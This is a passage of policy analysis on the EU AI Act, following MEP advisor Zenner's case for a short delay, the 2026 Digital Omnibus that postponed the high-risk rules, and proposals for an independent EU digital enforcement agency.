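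The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the text that parliament passed, requires the German government to review the new structure within 18 months. A second review, due by July 2029, must take into account whether the authorities think they have enough money, technology and staff.

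## Zenner's case for a short delay and the postponement of 2026

The Commission was behind schedule and most member states were unprepared. By June 2025 the Commission was reportedly considering postponing the AI Act's deadlines, under pressure from industry and the US government. In his interview with Jahangir that month, Zenner accepted a short delay but rejected a long one.

Zenner says that during the negotiations his political group, the European People's Party, warned together with the liberals that the timetable was too ambitious. Governments had to set up authorities, the Commission had to build the AI Office, companies needed risk-management systems, and someone had to write the standards. He doubted that all this could happen in one or two years. By his account, other negotiators dismissed the warning because they wanted the law to take effect quickly. By 2025 he felt "a little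 bit confirmed".

A strong majority had backed the AI Act, and Zenner saw no reason to reopen its political decisions or to pause it for long. He said that he and Voss would "maybe" support small delays so that the authorities could get organised. This is Zenner's account of Voss's view.

Zenner thought even a small delay was risky. Once the EU started changing the law, others could demand more changes, and the rest of the world might think that Europe no longer believed in its own rules. He therefore wanted the institutions to agree beforehand to make only a targeted change. The Commission would have to explain what it was delaying and why, admit that its own AI Office was not ready, and say what it would do with the extra time. He saw little leadership of that kind. He had heard that some people in the Commission wanted to make the Act's enforcement negotiable in tariff talks with the Trump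 administration, while others refused.

Zenner never said how long a small delay should be. The closest he came was an example in which the Commission promised to be ready after another six months. That is hard to reconcile with his remark a month earlier that authorities would need at least two to three years to build up capacity. Six months from August 2026 would have ended in February 2027, short of even the lower estimate. An authority can start work before it is fully staffed, but if readiness was the test, his estimate implied a longer delay than he was willing to accept.

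### "A few more months"

*Don't abandon our values*, an opinion piece by Zenner and Sebastian Hallensleben from around the same time, makes the case more sharply. Hallensleben chaired JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC group that writes the AI standards. Both wrote in a personal capacity. They call the idea of a pause "a loss of nerve" and argue that a significant delay would prolong legal uncertainty for European AI firms. They also reject any concession to the US government, which had reportedly asked the EU to stop enforcement. Yet they concede that "a few more months" to prepare for the high-risk rules "might even be imperative".

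Few people were better placed than Hallensleben to judge how long the standards would take, but in hindsight a few months looks optimistic. His group's first standard came out in October 2026, more than a year later, and covers only quality management. If the high-risk rules had started in February 2027, companies would have had little more than that standard to work with.

How much this matters depends on what the delay was for. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the law can apply without standards but needs national authorities to enforce it, and therefore considers the member states' delays the bigger problem. Zenner's reasoning was similar, since he wanted the time mainly for "a sufficient governance structure". Six months was probably not enough for that either, as only about ten of the 27 states had both types of authority in August 2026.

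The article also makes three proposals. The most practical is for small firms, which had to rely on a patchwork of guides, "some with questionable correctness". Zenner and Hallensleben wanted the Commission to combine legal guidance, flowcharts and checklists in one package, with a one-stop shop and financial incentives. The other two are an industrial strategy for computing power, cloud services and networks, and a digital enforcement agency. Zenner developed the agency proposal further in 2026.

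### From movable dates to fixed ones

The European Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start only after the Commission had confirmed that enough support was available, such as standards, common specifications or guidance. Annex III systems would then have six months to comply and Annex I systems twelve. If the Commission never gave that confirmation, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* (2026), a set of slides from DFN, the German research network. If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 March 2027, a seller of recruitment software would have had until 1 September to comply.

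This tied the length of the delay to its cause but made planning very difficult. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* calls the result "a moving target" for businesses. *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says it left developers, customers and regulators without legal certainty. The Commission would also have had to judge whether its own guidance was good enough.

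Parliament and the Council made the two latest possible dates fixed. This gave companies certainty, but the rules could no longer start early if the standards were ready. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but still disagreed about Annex I, the list of regulated products. They reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

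| Provision | Old date | New date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
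| Ban on AI systems for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

The sandbox date is the deadline for member states to set up their sandboxes, and the other dates are when rules start to apply. The Commission had wanted to give existing content generators until 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Kennedys' summary, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. An image generator released in September 2026 got no extra time.

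The omnibus also widens the AI Office's role. The office would supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a German authority would supervise one that a German start-up built on the same model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The office can inspect premises, impose fines and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. When a national authority asks it to look into one of these systems, it must say within four months whether it will act. It may also open an EU-level sandbox. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a requirement, but the text makes it optional.

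### How the result compares with Zenner's conditions

The omnibus set a delay of sixteen months, well beyond the "few" months Zenner had supported and more than twice the six in his example.

The scope of the omnibus is harder to judge. The postponement itself is targeted, because it did not change the existing prohibitions or the duties of GPAI providers. But Article 1 has 43 points, and only one rewrites the main application dates. Others weaken the duty to train staff in AI, let more companies process sensitive data to correct bias, and narrow the definition of a safety component. Machinery now falls mainly under its own sectoral law. The Future of Privacy Forum still calls the changes targeted, because the core obligations survived. Even so, Parliament and the Council reopened the law, which Zenner had hoped to avoid.

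The explanation meets his third condition only in part. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council blame late standards, late guidance and late national authorities. They don't acknowledge that guidance was the Commission's job or that the AI Office was short of staff. The closest they come is a new clause requiring "adequate resources" for the office, subject to the normal budget procedure. As for a plan, the Commission must have "measures in support of compliance" ready "in due time". A few have dates in August and September 2027, but the outstanding standards have none.

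The official reasons for the delay do not include US pressure. It may still have contributed, but standards were late and authorities were missing, which would have justified some delay without it.

In *Simplification of EU digital laws*, a set of slides for a finance conference in Hamburg on 2 July, Zenner (2026) welcomes the omnibus's later dates because they give compliance teams "breathing room". But he considers almost all of the benefits for finance procedural: "It changes how you file and when you comply", while a bank's duties stay the same. He does not say in the slides whether a 16-month delay is too long.

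His main complaint is that the omnibus doesn't fix the overlap between the AI Act and existing financial law, or reduce the number of authorities supervising the same bank. One slide reads "Simplification is not reform". Removing that overlap would probably require reopening the Act, which he opposed in 2025. He might accept changes if they followed a proper evaluation and weren't rushed, since he also criticises the accelerated lawmaking and the lack of evaluation between laws.

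### Who gains from waiting

A postponement, even the short one Zenner argues for, lets more systems escape the high-risk rules, because those rules largely exempt systems already on the market when they take effect. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warns that some of the most sensitive applications could stay outside the law permanently.

The final text makes this more plausible. Under recital 39, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date can go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements. A firm that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could still be selling that version to private employers years later. "Permanently" may be too strong, because software firms update their products often and a large update could bring a system under the rules. Systems for public authorities must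 still comply by August 2030. But firms have an incentive to launch early, and Zenner doesn't address it in the interview or the article.

The delay also leaves the public with less protection in the meantime. In a Euronews report (2025), Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, says a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. He was criticising the Commission's wider proposals on data as well as the delay. Data protection and discrimination law still offer some protection, but the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight won't apply to new credit-scoring systems until December 2027.

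Industry groups had the opposite complaint, that the changes didn't go far enough. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the European technology industry association, argued in February that companies couldn't realistically comply without standards, guidance and authorities. It accepted the delay as necessary but wanted deeper changes than the "modest" ones attached to it. *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*, from the German association Bitkom, welcomed the May deal but asked for medical devices and radio equipment to be treated the same way as machinery. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, dismissed the changes as largely cosmetic.

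Zenner agrees with these critics that extra time alone won't solve much. After a delay, the industry groups want lighter obligations for companies, whereas Zenner puts more weight on coherent laws and on who enforces them.

### What is out of date in the 2024 lists

Zenner's lists now need corrections beyond the two main dates. The Commission list needs updating because the post-market monitoring template is now voluntary and the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The guidelines on simpler quality management, originally for microenterprises, must now also cover small and medium-sized firms.

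Some of the Commission's tasks are new. Article 96 now requires it to issue a seventh set of guidelines, by 1 August 2027, on applying the AI Act together with existing product laws. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with both, and add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The omnibus leaves the Article 6(5) deadline for the guidelines on high-risk classification unchanged, although the Future of Privacy Forum gives them a new deadline in August 2027.

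In the member-state list, the sandbox entry needs the new deadline, and the August 2026 date on many enforcement tasks is now misleading. For example, the articles on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems formally apply, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The deadline for naming authorities is still August 2025, which some states missed.

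### An enforcement agency outside the Commission

The omnibus moved more enforcement to Brussels, as Zenner had wanted, but gave it to the Commission. On 1 September 2026, he and Maria Koomen, an independent technology and democracy analyst, set out an alternative in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen 2026). They argue that the Commission cannot be a credible enforcer while it also writes laws and negotiates with foreign governments. They point out that it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, after US tariff threats in 2025. That evidence concerns a different law, but the Commission also enforces the GPAI rules.

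They propose three steps:

- In the short term, a forum modelled on the one British regulators use would bring together the EU's bodies for data, platforms, AI and other digital fields. The Commission would chair it without a vote.
- With the 2028–2034 EU budget, the EU would turn an existing body, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. It could investigate and audit the largest platforms and GPAI providers and enforce the law against them.
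- In the long term, a change to the EU treaties would allow fully independent agencies for the whole digital market.

The order is meant to get around a legal problem. Since the Meroni judgment of 1958, EU agencies may hold only clearly defined executive powers, not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. A 2014 ruling relaxed this somewhat, but deciding whether a GPAI provider has done enough about a systemic risk takes a lot of judgement, so courts could still object to the second step. The political obstacles are at least as large. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, notes that Brussels and national capitals have resisted giving up powers and that governments don't want to pay for a costly new body.

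Zenner and Koomen cite 171 digital laws and 315 bodies at EU level in support of their case. These figures call for some caution. Zenner's July slides, which use data from April 2025, show 133 legislative initiatives and 82 governance mechanisms, so the later count presumably uses broader definitions. Koomen also told Bertuzzi that the roughly 300 bodies include national ones, which contradicts the paper.

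The argument for independence doesn't depend on the exact number. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) separately recommends moving some of the Commission's powers to an independent agency. It warns that a Commission under US pressure could give in or overreact by punishing foreign companies unfairly.

The agency would arrive late for the AI Act's high-risk rules, since the new budget starts in 2028 and the Annex III rules apply from December 2027. The agency is also planned for the largest platforms and GPAI providers, so an ordinary recruitment-software firm would still answer to a national authority, which many governments have yet to set up.
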